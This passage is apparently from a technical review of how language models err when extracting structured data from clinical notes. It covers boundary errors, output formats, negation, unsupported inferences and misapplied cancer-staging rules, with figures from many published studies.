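A catch-all category is difficult in another way. In one task from *PromptCBLUE*, a collection of Chinese medical language tasks (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a fine-tuned model sorted medical search queries by purpose, such as treatment, cost or causes. If no label fitted, it had to answer "not in the given categories". Its F1 for this answer was 60.2%, the lowest of any label.

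To correctly label a query as fitting none of the listed categories, a model has to rule out every one of them. A query about how to sleep so that a breech baby turns head-down fitted none, but the model labelled it "precautions", a similar category. It also made the opposite error, rejecting every category for "how to lose weight quickly" although the reference label was "treatment plan". The task was harder still because the lists varied between prompts and sometimes deliberately left out a query's usual label, so the same query could have different correct answers in different prompts.

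These were search queries, but clinical schemas have similar categories, such as "other adverse event" or "unknown". It probably helps to define these categories in the prompt, with examples of near misses, instead of relying on the word "other".

PromptCBLUE also shows that label confusion can be a minor problem. It tested a fine-tuned model, Baichuan-13B, on a task with nine types of medical entity. Of the model's 1,996 predictions, 71.3% were completely right, 5.2% had the wrong label, 11.4% had the wrong span boundaries, and 13.1% marked something that was not an entity. The model also missed 13.6% of the reference items entirely.

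### Receptor status in pathology reports

In field filling, "not reported" often serves as the "none of the above" option. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* (Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues, 2026) used four small commercial models to extract receptor status from 532 breast cancer pathology reports. The oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2 could each be recorded as positive, negative, equivocal or not reported. Here, a missed item is a result in the report that the model records as "not reported", a spurious item is a result the model records when the report gives none, and a confused label is, for example, a negative result recorded as positive.

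Jain and colleagues describe two models with opposite weaknesses when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4o mini had a precision of only 56% to 60% on HER2, which they take as a sign of false positives. GPT-5 nano had a recall of 62.2% on ER, so it was more likely to miss results.

GPT-4o mini's low precision on HER2 may reflect confusion between values more than invented results. Its F1 never exceeded 56.6% with any prompt, so its recall was probably no better than its precision. When a prompt asked for the evidence step by step, its accuracy was about 95% but its F1 was still 56.6%. Such a large gap suggests that F1 is an average over the possible values, so a few mistakes on a rare value such as "equivocal" could lower it considerably.

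GPT-5 nano's misses may also have more than one cause. Jain and colleagues recorded a value as "not reported" when a program could not read it from the output, so formatting failures count as missed results. They don't say how many formatting failures there were. The step-by-step prompt raised the model's accuracy on ER from about 70% to 95%, but without that count it is unclear whether the model read the reports better or just produced more readable output.

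The team also used the extracted values to identify triple-negative breast cancer, in which all three markers are negative. GPT-4o mini with the step-by-step prompt found 45 of the 53 cases and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 479 patients. GPT-5 nano without any examples found 44 cases and also wrongly flagged 2 patients, even though about 160 of its ER values were wrong. It missed only nine triple-negative cases, so nearly all of the wrong values must have been in other patients. If the model recorded a positive ER result as "not reported", the patient still did not count as triple-negative, so the error did not change the final answer. That error would matter to a doctor using the same table to decide who should receive hormone therapy, which works only against receptor-positive tumours.

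## Boundary errors in BIO tagging and span marking

A model can find the right item and assign it the right type but include a word too many or too few in the span. This mistake is often clinically trivial, but exact-match scoring penalizes it more than leaving the item out.

### How an edge goes wrong

Many boundary errors occur at the start of a phrase. Hu and colleagues read outputs from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models had trouble identifying whether an item should include an article ("the" in "the study drug") or a modifier ("another large" in "another large stroke"). The end of a phrase can be just as uncertain. One example in their prompt marks "osteoarthritis of the knees" as a single problem, but in a dataset with a separate label for body parts, the item might end at "osteoarthritis". It can also be unclear whether a drug item should include the dose, as with "metformin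 500 mg" in the invented note.

Whether joined items should be marked as one span or two also depends on the annotation convention. Ye and Mitchell counted marking "tacrolimus and prednisolone" as one chemical as a model error. But in the Japanese progress notes that Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, "perforation or abscess" is marked as a single disease. A model can't tell from the note alone which convention applies.

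A single row of BIO tags cannot record both a term and another term nested inside it, because each token gets only one tag. In GENIA, a collection of annotated biology abstracts, "activated lymphocytes" is an item, and so is "lymphocytes" inside it. Other items are not continuous. In "pain in the left and right knee", the words "left and" interrupt the phrase for pain in the right knee. Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026) report in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* that such items make up roughly 6.5% to 8.5% of one set of patients' forum posts about medicines. Goel and colleagues left them out of their medication study, where they were under 1% of the data.

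People also disagree about boundaries. Two experienced annotators labelled ten of the Japanese notes for Shimizu and colleagues, following the same guidelines. They agreed on 71 of 87 items if any overlap counted, but on only 61 if the boundaries had to be identical. They therefore marked different boundaries for about one in seven of the items they both found, and no prompt can be expected to remove such disagreements.

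### The double penalty

Suppose the reference has 10 items and a model returns 10, of which 7 match exactly and 3 have a wrong edge. Under relaxed match all 10 are true positives, and F1 is 1.00. Under exact match, each wrong edge counts twice, once as a false positive and once as a false negative:

```
precision = 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70
recall    = 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70
F1        = 0.70
```

If the model had left out the three difficult items, precision would be 7/7, recall would still be 7/10, and F1 would rise to 0.82. Exact match gives a better score to a model that misses a stroke than to one that marks "another large stroke" instead of "stroke". A team that tunes a prompt on exact F1 alone may therefore make the model less likely to mark anything with an uncertain boundary.

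Relaxed match is too lenient, because an overlap of one word is enough. A compromise is to require a minimum overlap, such as half of the text covered by either span. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) used this rule to separate boundary errors from complete misses. Recall rose, so some of the apparent misses were boundary errors, but many decisions were still missing. The result of such a rule can depend on whether overlap is measured in characters or tokens. Matching "metformin" against "metformin 500 mg" would pass by characters (9 of 16) but fail by tokens (1 of 3).

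### Which parts of the prompt moved the edges

Hu and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their study is old, but it is still one of the few to report both kinds of match at each stage of building a prompt. For the synthetic discharge summaries and the VAERS vaccine reports, the models returned a copy of the text with inline tags. The first prompt gave only the task and format, and the team then added the guidelines, the error-based rules and some randomly drawn examples, one after another.

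These are GPT-4's results on the discharge summaries. The last two columns can be calculated from the published recall figures because the test set has 284 items.

| Prompt | Relaxed F1 | Exact F1 | Gap | Items found | Found with a wrong edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and format | 0.804 | 0.514 | 0.290 | 242 | 87 |
| + guidelines | 0.827 | 0.523 | 0.304 | 261 | 97 |
| + error-based rules | 0.838 | 0.526 | 0.312 | 258 | 96 |
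| + one example | 0.849 | 0.532 | 0.317 | 254 | 95 |
| + five examples | 0.861 | 0.593 | 0.268 | 263 | 82 |
| BioClinicalBERT (fine-tuned) | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.116 | 252 | 29 |

The guidelines and error-based rules helped GPT-4 find 16 more items. But it also marked more items with a wrong boundary than before, and the gap between the two scores widened, even though the guidelines limited marking to complete noun phrases and adjective phrases. Five examples helped more with boundaries. With them, GPT-4 found only 5 more items than with the prompt that had rules but no examples, but it marked 19 more exactly.

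BioClinicalBERT found fewer items than GPT-4 did when given five examples, but only 29 of the items it found had a wrong boundary. It had learned the dataset's conventions from about 800 annotated items.

It would be easy to conclude that examples fix edges, but the other results don't support this. Exact and relaxed F1 have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives the share of matched items whose edges are right:

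| Model and dataset | Full instructions, no examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, discharge summaries | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5, discharge summaries | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-4, vaccine reports | 73% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, vaccine reports | 77% | 70% |

Only one of the four cases shows a clear improvement, and it rests on a single random choice of five examples. On the vaccine reports, the full prompt took GPT-4's relaxed F1 from 0.583 to 0.736 and its exact F1 from 0.408 to 0.542, mostly because it found more of the items. (The paper's abstract gives the first of these figures as 0.593.)

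Hu and colleagues found mostly boundary errors on the discharge summaries, but they reviewed only 20 random sentences from each model's output, too few to rank the error types with confidence. The sample may also favour boundary errors because it included sentences with both false positives and false negatives, and a single wrong boundary produces one of each.

Fine-tuning has a much larger effect on boundaries. In the Japanese case reports that Han and colleagues used, MedGemma-27B, the best model without fine-tuning, had exactly the right text in about 65% of its matches. The share was 96% for a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, and 91% and 95% for the two BERT classifiers. Generative models can evidently learn a dataset's boundary conventions, but they seem to need far more examples than the five that Hu and colleagues put in a prompt.

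### Writing BIO tags as text

Unlike a token classifier, a generative model has to write the tags one after another, and nothing forces it to write the right number. If it leaves out a single O in the invented note, every later tag moves one place to the left:

```
Note      Denies chest pain . Mother had breast cancer . Started metformin 500 mg .
Correct   O      B     I    O O      O   B      I      O O       B         O   O  O
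One lost  O      B     I    O O      B   I      O      O B       O         O   O
```

The program now reads "had breast" as a problem and "Started" as a treatment. Exact F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.33, although the model may have identified all three items correctly. Relaxed F1 is 0.67, because "had breast" overlaps "breast cancer" and so counts as correct.

Asking the model to repeat each token beside its tag makes the output longer but lets a program realign the tags with the source text. If the model merges "500" and "mg" into "500mg", or skips a full stop, the program can correct the alignment at the next word. This works only if the program matches words rather than just counting lines.

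Repeating the tokens does not prevent invalid sequences. A model might tag "breast" as O and "cancer" as I, which continues an item that never began. The program can treat "cancer" as the start of a new item, which gives a boundary error, or discard it, which gives a missed item. Discarding it produces the higher exact F1 because of the double penalty for boundary errors, so two teams that handle invalid tags differently could get different scores from the same output.

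In *Large Language Models Struggle in Token-Level Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models to write one token and its tag on each line. The texts were articles about rare diseases written for the public, not patient notes. GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) had an average F1 of 0.277 across five entity types without examples and 0.321 with five examples. In 50 random sentences, its most common error was a wrong boundary. The team's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter medical model mostly missed entities.

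Lu and colleagues suggest that BIO tags are unfamiliar to models trained to predict ordinary text. That is plausible, but they did not test another format, and their entity types are hard to tell apart in any format (disease and rare disease, sign and symptom). GPT-4's precision for symptoms was below 0.10 with every prompt, which looks more like a problem with the definition of a symptom than with the tags.

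*Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2025) later used the same collection of articles but asked for a plain list of names. GPT-4o got an F1 of 0.776 for rare diseases, while GPT-4 with BIO tags and five examples had reached 0.596. The format may have contributed to the higher score, but so may the newer model, the choice of examples for their similarity to each text, and scoring that compared only the names, not their positions.

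Boundary errors were still common. Xi and colleagues found that they made up 20% of all outcomes, including correct ones, for rare diseases and 31% for signs. These shares may be too high, because their program paired any two leftover items that shared a word. For example, "Marfan syndrome" and "Down syndrome" could count as a boundary error, when the model had missed one disease and reported another.

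### Comparing the output designs

Direct comparisons are more informative, though most of them use fine-tuned models or non-clinical text. Epron and colleagues fine-tuned two very small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on twelve formats. Seven of their eight datasets were biomedical abstracts. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on five formats, and their datasets included GENIA. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compared formats in prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on abstracts with disease names marked. The only comparison on hospital notes comes from Goel and colleagues, who tried two formats with PaLM 2 on 29 discharge summaries. F1 was as follows:

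| Study and model | A tag for every token | Inline markup | Quoted text | Character positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epron and colleagues, 0.5B | 44% | 82% | 81% | about 10% |
| Epron and colleagues, 1B | 60% | 83% | 82% | about 12% |
| Zhan and colleagues, average on GENIA | not tested | 79% | 78% | 35% |
| *LLMs are Better Than You Think*, GPT-4o mini | not tested | 71% | 78% | not tested |
| *LLMs are Better Than You Think*, GPT-4o | not tested | 80% | 83% | not tested |
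| Goel and colleagues, PaLM 2 | 82% | not tested | 81% | not tested |

Asking for character positions is the only design that fails in every test, including the one by Semin and colleagues. The positions are often only slightly off. In one sentence from Epron and colleagues, they were five characters too early and picked out "less co" instead of "corneal". Numbering the words in the input helps because the model can copy a number instead of counting. On the non-clinical text that Semin and colleagues used, this raised F1 for Llama-3.3-70B from 27.7% to 70.0%, still well below the F1 for inline tags.

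The two studies of token-by-token tags used different formats, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Epron and colleagues asked for the tags alone, so one missing tag shifts the rest. Goel and colleagues had PaLM 2 repeat each word next to its tag, on passages of about 250 characters, so the program could realign the words and an error could not spread far. They also tried ten versions of this prompt and only five of the other, which may account for the one-point difference. BIO tagging therefore doesn't always perform badly in a prompt, but it uses a lot of output for no clear gain.

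Neither inline markup nor quoted text is consistently better. Inline markup did slightly better after fine-tuning, while quoted text did better in prompts for the GPT models, though the difference was smaller with the larger model. Details of the design can matter as much as the general type. *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model did better with lightweight boundary symbols than with HTML tags, which became complicated when Chinese medical terms were nested. Inline markup also does not guarantee accurate boundaries. With inline markup and one annotated note as an example, GPT-4o reached an exact F1 of only 56% on the Japanese progress notes, compared with 82% for the small Llama model that Shimizu and colleagues fine-tuned.

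### Matching quoted text back to the note

When a model quotes an item from a note, a program must search the note to find the item's position. Goel and colleagues built a resolver that does this with a fuzzy search, which allows small spelling differences. Any item the resolver could not find became a missed item.

The search has to tolerate small differences because models tend to correct irregularities in the text they copy. Semin and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B returned "Saint - Gaudens" without the spaces around the hyphen. In clinical notes, this tendency affects misspelled drug names and irregular abbreviations. In their published prompt, Goel and colleagues ask for the exact characters, "including punctuation, and typos", but they still needed the fuzzy search. However, a search that is too tolerant could attach one drug's record to another with a similar name, such as hydralazine,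 which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety. Their names differ by only three letters.

The same published prompts show that people make boundary errors too. Both prompts contain the phrase "diclofenac for one month as needed". The BIO example labels all of "for one month as needed" as a duration, while the quoted-text example labels "for one month" as the duration and "as needed" as the frequency. The second example also includes incorrect character positions. The position for ibuprofen is off by one, and the start of "abdominal discomfort" is off by five.

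Sometimes a model rewords an item so heavily that no search can find its exact position in the note. *A Large Language Model Based Pipeline for Review of Systems Entity Recognition* (2025) tested four models on the part of clinical notes that lists symptoms by organ system. Many of the answers that matched only loosely were rephrasings. When the pipeline also attributed each item to its source text, the models found more of the 340 items, and the best exact-match rate rose from 81.8% to 85.6%. But the total number of loose matches across the four models also rose, from 139 to 153. Attribution seems to have helped the models find items more than it helped them copy the wording.

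Constrained decoding can prevent all copying errors. In a version developed by Semin and colleagues, the model can start an item at any word in the input, but must then either copy the next token of the input or close the quotation. Every item therefore appears verbatim in the input, though it can still start or end in the wrong place. With Gemma 4 31B, this method achieved the best score in their named-entity test, 89.8%, but it lowered F1 for Llama-3.3-70B by about two points. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a hospital would have to run the model itself.

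None of these methods determines which of several identical mentions the model's output refers to. If the resolver always picks the first "chest pain" in a note, chest pain reported in the evening could be marked as absent because the patient denied it that morning. Such repeats are less likely in short passages.

Another option is to ask the model for an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second mention. Semin and colleagues found that this raised F1 by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial task with many repeated phrases. It made no clear difference on ordinary named entities, which seldom occurred twice in the same short text. The benefit for clinical notes is probably somewhere between these results, because clinicians often repeat a diagnosis in several sections. Inline markup avoids ambiguity about which mention is meant, because the tags are placed around the mention itself.

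### When edges matter

Span boundaries matter in de-identification, where a program removes names and other identifying details before a hospital shares its notes. If the model marks only "Maria" in "Maria Lopez", the surname stays in the note, yet relaxed match would count this as a success. A span that is too long only removes a harmless word, so the number of identifying characters left in the notes is a more useful measure than exact F1.

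Boundary errors also matter when people use a model's output to prepare training data. A classifier learns from the tag on every token, so a wrong edge trains it on a wrong tag. Correcting edges also takes time. Goel and colleagues estimated that changing an existing span added about 21 seconds to an expert annotator's work and adding a missing one about 17, while deleting a spurious one made no measurable difference. For these annotators, a span with a wrong edge therefore saved no time compared with one the model had missed.

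Span boundaries matter much less when the question is whether a patient has a condition. "Stroke" and "another large stroke" both give the answer yes. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which compares notes with the tables in a patient's record, describes a similar case. Given "No rash", the annotators and the system could both extract "rash" but link it to different table entries, even though both versions record that the patient had no rash. The team therefore used a language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. The model agreed with the human reviewers 99.5% of the time under strict rules and 95.4% under more lenient ones.

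Words at the edge of a span can determine the answer even to a yes-or-no question. If a model marks only "lung cancer" in "small cell lung cancer", a registry can still count the patient as having cancer, but a researcher looking for patients with the small cell subtype will miss the case. Exact match and relaxed match each score the loss of "small cell" the same as the loss of "the".

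## Unsupported inferences, misread context and misapplied rules

An extracted item can be false even when its label is permitted and its boundaries are exact. Three of the examples in the table come from the invented note, and one comes from a sentence added to it. The last comes from a lung cancer report, from which the model has to work out the T category, the part of the cancer stage that describes the primary tumour.

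| Text | Extracted fact | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Started metformin 500 mg. | The patient has diabetes. | unsupported inference |
| Denies chest pain. | The patient has chest pain. | missed negation |
| Mother had breast cancer. | The patient has breast cancer. | wrong person |
| CT tomorrow to rule out pulmonary embolism. | The patient has a pulmonary embolism and has had a CT scan. | possible and planned events treated as actual |
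| Tumour size 2.0 cm. | The tumour is T2. | wrong rule |

The note never mentions diabetes. It mentions chest pain, breast cancer and pulmonary embolism, but the model failed to account for the words showing that the problem is absent, somebody else's or only suspected. The model got the tumour size right but misapplied the staging rule. The seventh edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) staging manual classifies a lung tumour of this size as T1 unless it has invaded certain structures.

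These errors need different remedies. Telling the model to extract only what the note states might keep an unstated diagnosis of diabetes out of the table, but taken literally, that instruction would also rule out working out a T category from tumor size.

### Facts that the text does not support

Unsupported inferences can be common in real notes. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), a model extracted diagnostic clues from Korean interview notes and from English translations of them. The researchers could not verify 301 of the 997 clues from the Korean notes (30.2%) or 134 of the 1,003 from the translations (13.4%). Some were clinically plausible, such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression, or a past diagnosis where the note described only persistent symptoms. Others were language errors, such as writing "grandmother" for "mother". The lower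 rate in English suggests that the language caused many of the Korean errors.

*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* has a finer breakdown, though from passages of biomedical articles and not patient notes. Llama 3 8B proposed the biological processes that each passage referred to, and GPT-4o mini filtered the proposals. The team then read 104 apparent false positives from 20 random passages. It found that 18 of them (17.3%) were correct and missing from the reference labels, and sorted the other 86 by how the model had gone wrong:

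| Error | What the model did | Number | Share of all 104 | Share of the 86 true errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context over-generalization | took one observation as proof of a whole process | 31 | 29.8% | 36% |
| Inferential overreach | added a causal step that the text does not contain | 28 | 26.9% | 33% |
| Lexical triggering | reacted to a keyword, such as a gene name | 11 | 10.6% | 13% |
| Granularity mismatch | chose a term that was too broad or too narrow | 11 | 10.6% | 13% |
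| Semantic scope shift | chose a different kind of process, such as memory for learning | 5 | 4.8% | 6% |

Over-generalization and overreach together make up 69% of the true errors. The paper's figures for them, 29.8% and 26.9%, are shares of all 104 cases, though it presents them as shares of the true errors. In a clinical note, over-generalization might mean recording heart failure because the patient has swollen ankles, and overreach might mean adding diabetes to explain a metformin prescription. The sample is too small to show which of the two is more common, especially as errors from the same passage are probably related.

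The prompts already included the instruction "make sure not to add any information". But they also included a request for all the processes "involved in the phenomenon", and the filter was allowed to keep concepts an expert would plausibly infer. A general warning against additions is unlikely to work when other instructions call for them.

### Strict grounding or clinical inference

Doctors routinely draw conclusions that nobody has stated, so people disagree about which of a model's additions are errors. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), the research group at Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, argues that strict checks count far too many additions as errors. The study tested note writing rather than data extraction. A model turned 100 consultation transcripts into SOAP notes, which have sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective),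 the assessment and the plan. A language model then judged every claim in the notes.

The judge rejected an average of 35.2% of claims when instructed to reject anything the conversation did not explicitly state. A second version, which could look up medical terms in a reference collection, accepted paraphrases and any conclusion a trained clinician would draw. It rejected 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators rejected.

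The paper's main example is a patient with burning stomach pain after meals who takes ibuprofen every day. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never names a diagnosis, and the generated note lists peptic ulcer disease. Of the two judges, only the strict one rejected this diagnosis. Both rejected a family history of colorectal cancer, which had no basis in the conversation, and an allergy to sulfonamides, which contradicted it.

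However, part of the gap between 35.2% and 9.1% comes from rewording that involves little inference. The strict judge also rejected "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril where the patient had used its brand name, Zestril. Most people who want extracted facts to be grounded in the text would accept both. The second judge and the human annotators had similar averages, but they may have rejected different claims.

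The more permissive standard also has risks. The second judge accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist, although the doctor had not mentioned a referral. That may be a useful suggestion in a draft that the doctor will review, but it would be false in a table of planned referrals. The sample note also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking, but the transcript includes only the duration, about fifteen years. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if the patient smoked about a pack a day, which nobody stated.

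Neither standard suits every field, so the schema has to say for each one whether the model may infer a value. For the invented note, a hospital might choose these rules:

| Field | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses documented for the patient | only if stated | none |
| Possible diabetes, for manual review | inference allowed, with the evidence | yes, because of metformin |
| Current drugs | brand and generic names are equivalent | metformin |
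| Reason for metformin | only if stated | not stated |

When the correct answers include implied diagnoses, as in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, a ban on inference would cause omissions similar to the implied-inference errors in MedError. Annotators need to follow the same rule as the model for each field, or an audit will count differences between two reasonable standards as model errors.

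### Negation, relatives and possibilities

Simple negation is now a fairly small problem, but other kinds of context are harder. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, compared GPT-4o with models trained on the 2010 i2b2 hospital notes. Each model received a medical problem with its surrounding text and had to give its status. F1 was as follows:

| Status | Test cases | GPT-4o, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | BioBERT classifier |
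|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
| Absent | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Associated with someone else | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Possible | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| Hypothetical | 445 | 0.677 | 0.911 | 0.918 |

The team works for John Snow Labs, which sells the competing models. The team also had to disguise the medical terms before sending the notes to GPT-4o, which may have lowered that model's scores.

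The large gap on "hypothetical" probably comes from an annotation convention. In one of the dataset's examples, a patient is to take hydrocodone as needed for pain, and the annotators marked the pain as hypothetical. The trained models could learn this convention from examples, but GPT-4o was unlikely to infer it from the prompt, which defined the label only as a condition that is "part of a hypothetical scenario". On "possible", by contrast, even the trained models scored below 0.80, which suggests that people apply the label inconsistently.

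Newer models do better on negation. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 1,200 radiology reports from Taiwan. The models had to remove statements that ruled out a finding, and were scored on whether they handled twelve alert words, such as "fracture" and "infarct", correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. Small classifiers trained on 4,200 labelled reports reached 0.982 to 0.985.

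Gemma 4 caught 97.4% of negations in ordinary sentences but 81.5% of telegraphic ones, such as "(–) Metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat caught 98.8% and 97.2%, respectively.

Weng and colleagues also had to decide how to label suspected findings. They treated "R/O pneumonia" (rule out pneumonia) as a possible finding that should trigger an alert. But when a report found no infarct and suggested an MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct if indicated", they treated the infarct as ruled out. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model has to use the rest of the report to tell them apart. Only nine alert words in the test set appeared in harmless speculation like this, too few to measure how well the models handle it.

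Whether a model assigns a condition to the right family member is hard to measure for the same reason. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* (2025) describes a Spanish child's report that mentioned tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect, in a fetus from the mother's earlier pregnancy. All the systems tested, including a fine-tuned Llama 3, wrongly assigned the defect to the child. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (2026), models did worse on family history than on plainly stated conditions such as diabetes.

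### The right value and the wrong rule

In *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can read a report correctly and still get the stage wrong. They gave GPT-3.5 lung cancer pathology reports and asked for the T category, the N category (spread to lymph nodes), the overall stage and the tumour type. The prompt named the seventh edition of the AJCC manual and gave one worked example of its rules.

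| Field | Reports with an answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour type | 745 | under 1% |
| N category | 726 | 8.5% |
| T category | 753 | 12.6% |
| Overall stage | 726 | 23.6% |

The model was almost always right about the tumour type, which the report usually names. In most T category errors, it had found the correct tumour size but applied the wrong threshold. It put a 2 cm tumour and a 10 cm tumour in T2, although the manual puts them in T1 and T3. Of about 95 errors, 67 were T1 tumours it called T2.

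The model often assigned the N category by the number of affected lymph nodes, although the manual uses their location. The overall stage combines the other categories, so errors in them can carry over to it. The model misclassified 56 stage II cancers as stage III. In 22 of these it had already made a mistake in the T or N category, and in the other 34 it combined the categories incorrectly.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 make fewer of these errors. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports*, gave three generations of GPT the same prompt and 552 scan reports covering six cancers. The prompt named the eighth edition of the staging manual but did not include its rules.

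| Model | T correct | N correct | M correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 79.0% | 76.1% |
| Junior radiologists | 77.9% | 71.9% | 67.9% |

Xu and colleagues also report overall accuracies of 59.6%, 74.3% and 82.1% for the three models and 77.0% for the radiologists. The paper defines the radiologists' score by counting a case as correct only when all three parts are correct. If that definition applies throughout, these figures can't be right, because overall accuracy could be no higher than the accuracy for M (spread to other organs). The models rank in the same order on every measure, so the improvement between generations is more trustworthy than the overall figures.

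Misapplied rules cause only some of these errors. Xu and colleagues attribute many of the N and M errors to cautious wording such as "suspicious for metastasis", which leaves the model to decide whether a possibility counts as a finding.

*Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging* (Ai, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested even newer models on 104 MRI reports. The study excluded reports without enough detail for staging, such as those that didn't give tumour depth.

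| Model or reader | T correct | N correct | Overall stage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.3% | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.8% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Oral surgeon | 76.9% | 76.9% | 68.3% |
| Oncologist | 74.0% | 77.9% | 71.2% |

The differences among the GPT models and Gemini were not statistically significant. Ai and colleagues suggest that the low T scores came partly from a 2020 update to the rules, which the models applied inconsistently. They did not count how many errors came from misapplying the rules and how many from misreading.

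A wrong T category often leaves the overall stage unchanged, because advanced lymph node disease can determine the stage by itself. The error can still affect treatment. Surgeons can usually operate on T4a tumours, while many T4b tumours call for palliative care. GPT-5.4 put 7 of the 18 T4b tumours in a lower category.

The choice of rules can also change a model's accuracy on the same reports. In *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports* (2025), GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.79 for the T category under one international staging system and 0.84 under another.

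### "Only what is explicitly stated"

The simplest remedy for unsupported inferences is to tell the model not to make them, but none of these studies measured the effect of that instruction alone. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models' (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, though they used ten published papers on COVID-19 models instead of patient notes. They asked GPT-4 for six facts about each paper and tried up to seven versions of each prompt. Later versions of their example prompt told the model not to infer and to return "unspecified" if the paper did not state the answer. Correct answers rose from 26 to 43 out of 60.

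The team changed other wording at the same time and tested each version on the same ten papers, so the ban on inference may explain little of the gain. With the final prompts, GPT-4 got 28 of 30 answers right on plainly stated facts, such as the type of model, but only 15 of 30 on how the papers dealt with human behaviour. In 8 of the 15 wrong answers on human behaviour, GPT-4 reported a topic that the reviewers had not found in the paper, and in 3 it missed a topic that was there.

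*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese hospital group's model sometimes invented an average body temperature. The team told the model not to introduce new values or inferences, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they had the software display the recorded vital signs directly. The paper gives no error rates.

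A ban on inference will also remove some correct facts. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* estimates that about 20% of the concepts in its reference labels are only implied by the text, so a strict ban could cap recall there at about 80%. The paper used a milder filter, in which GPT-4o mini discarded concepts it classified as irrelevant but could keep implied ones. On abstracts about human disease traits, the filter raised precision from 53.0% to 68.6% but lowered recall from 53.0% to 46.9%, so it removed about one in nine of the correct concepts that had been extracted.

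### A "not stated" option and a supporting quotation

When Huang and colleagues told the model to answer "Unknown" if the report contained no evidence, and also asked it for a comment, accuracy on their 78 development reports rose from 85.4% to 86.5%. If that figure is an average over the four fields, the gain is only three or four answers. "Unknown" was already a permitted value, so the result shows the effect of stressing that option rather than adding it.

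Even with that instruction, the model did not use the option reliably. For blank reports, it usually made up a patient. For 15 files with no report form, it answered "unknown" 5 times and invented a patient the other 10. Detecting empty files with a program before they reach the model is safer than relying on the prompt.

A model given a "not stated" option can also miss facts that the note only implies, since it may select that option whenever the answer requires some interpretation. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

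If the prompt asks the model for a supporting quotation, a script can check that the quoted words are in the note. This would catch an invented body temperature, but the model can still quote the note accurately and draw a false conclusion. It could support a diagnosis of diabetes with "Started metformin 500 mg", or report chest pain by quoting only the words "chest pain" from a sentence that denies it. Asking for the whole sentence makes the negation easier for a reviewer to see.

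*Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* (2026) tested a model that always quoted the nursing notes it relied on. Experts still rejected 24 of its 113 entries on medical history (21%) and 11 of its 106 entries on mobility and daily life (10%). The study didn't test the model without quotations, so it doesn't show whether they reduced errors. Requiring quotations can make a model leave out some implied facts, because a conclusion that rests on several scattered remarks has no single sentence to support it.

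Asking for evidence does not prevent a model from misapplying rules. Huang and colleagues asked for evidence with every answer, and the model cited the tumour size of 2 cm to support an incorrect T2 classification.

### Separate fields for status and person

If a schema has only a "problem" field, the model can't record that the patient denied chest pain or that the patient's mother was the one with cancer. It has to omit the problem or list it as if the patient had it. With one more field for whether the problem is present, absent or possible, and another for the person it refers to, the model can include the problem without attributing it to the patient.

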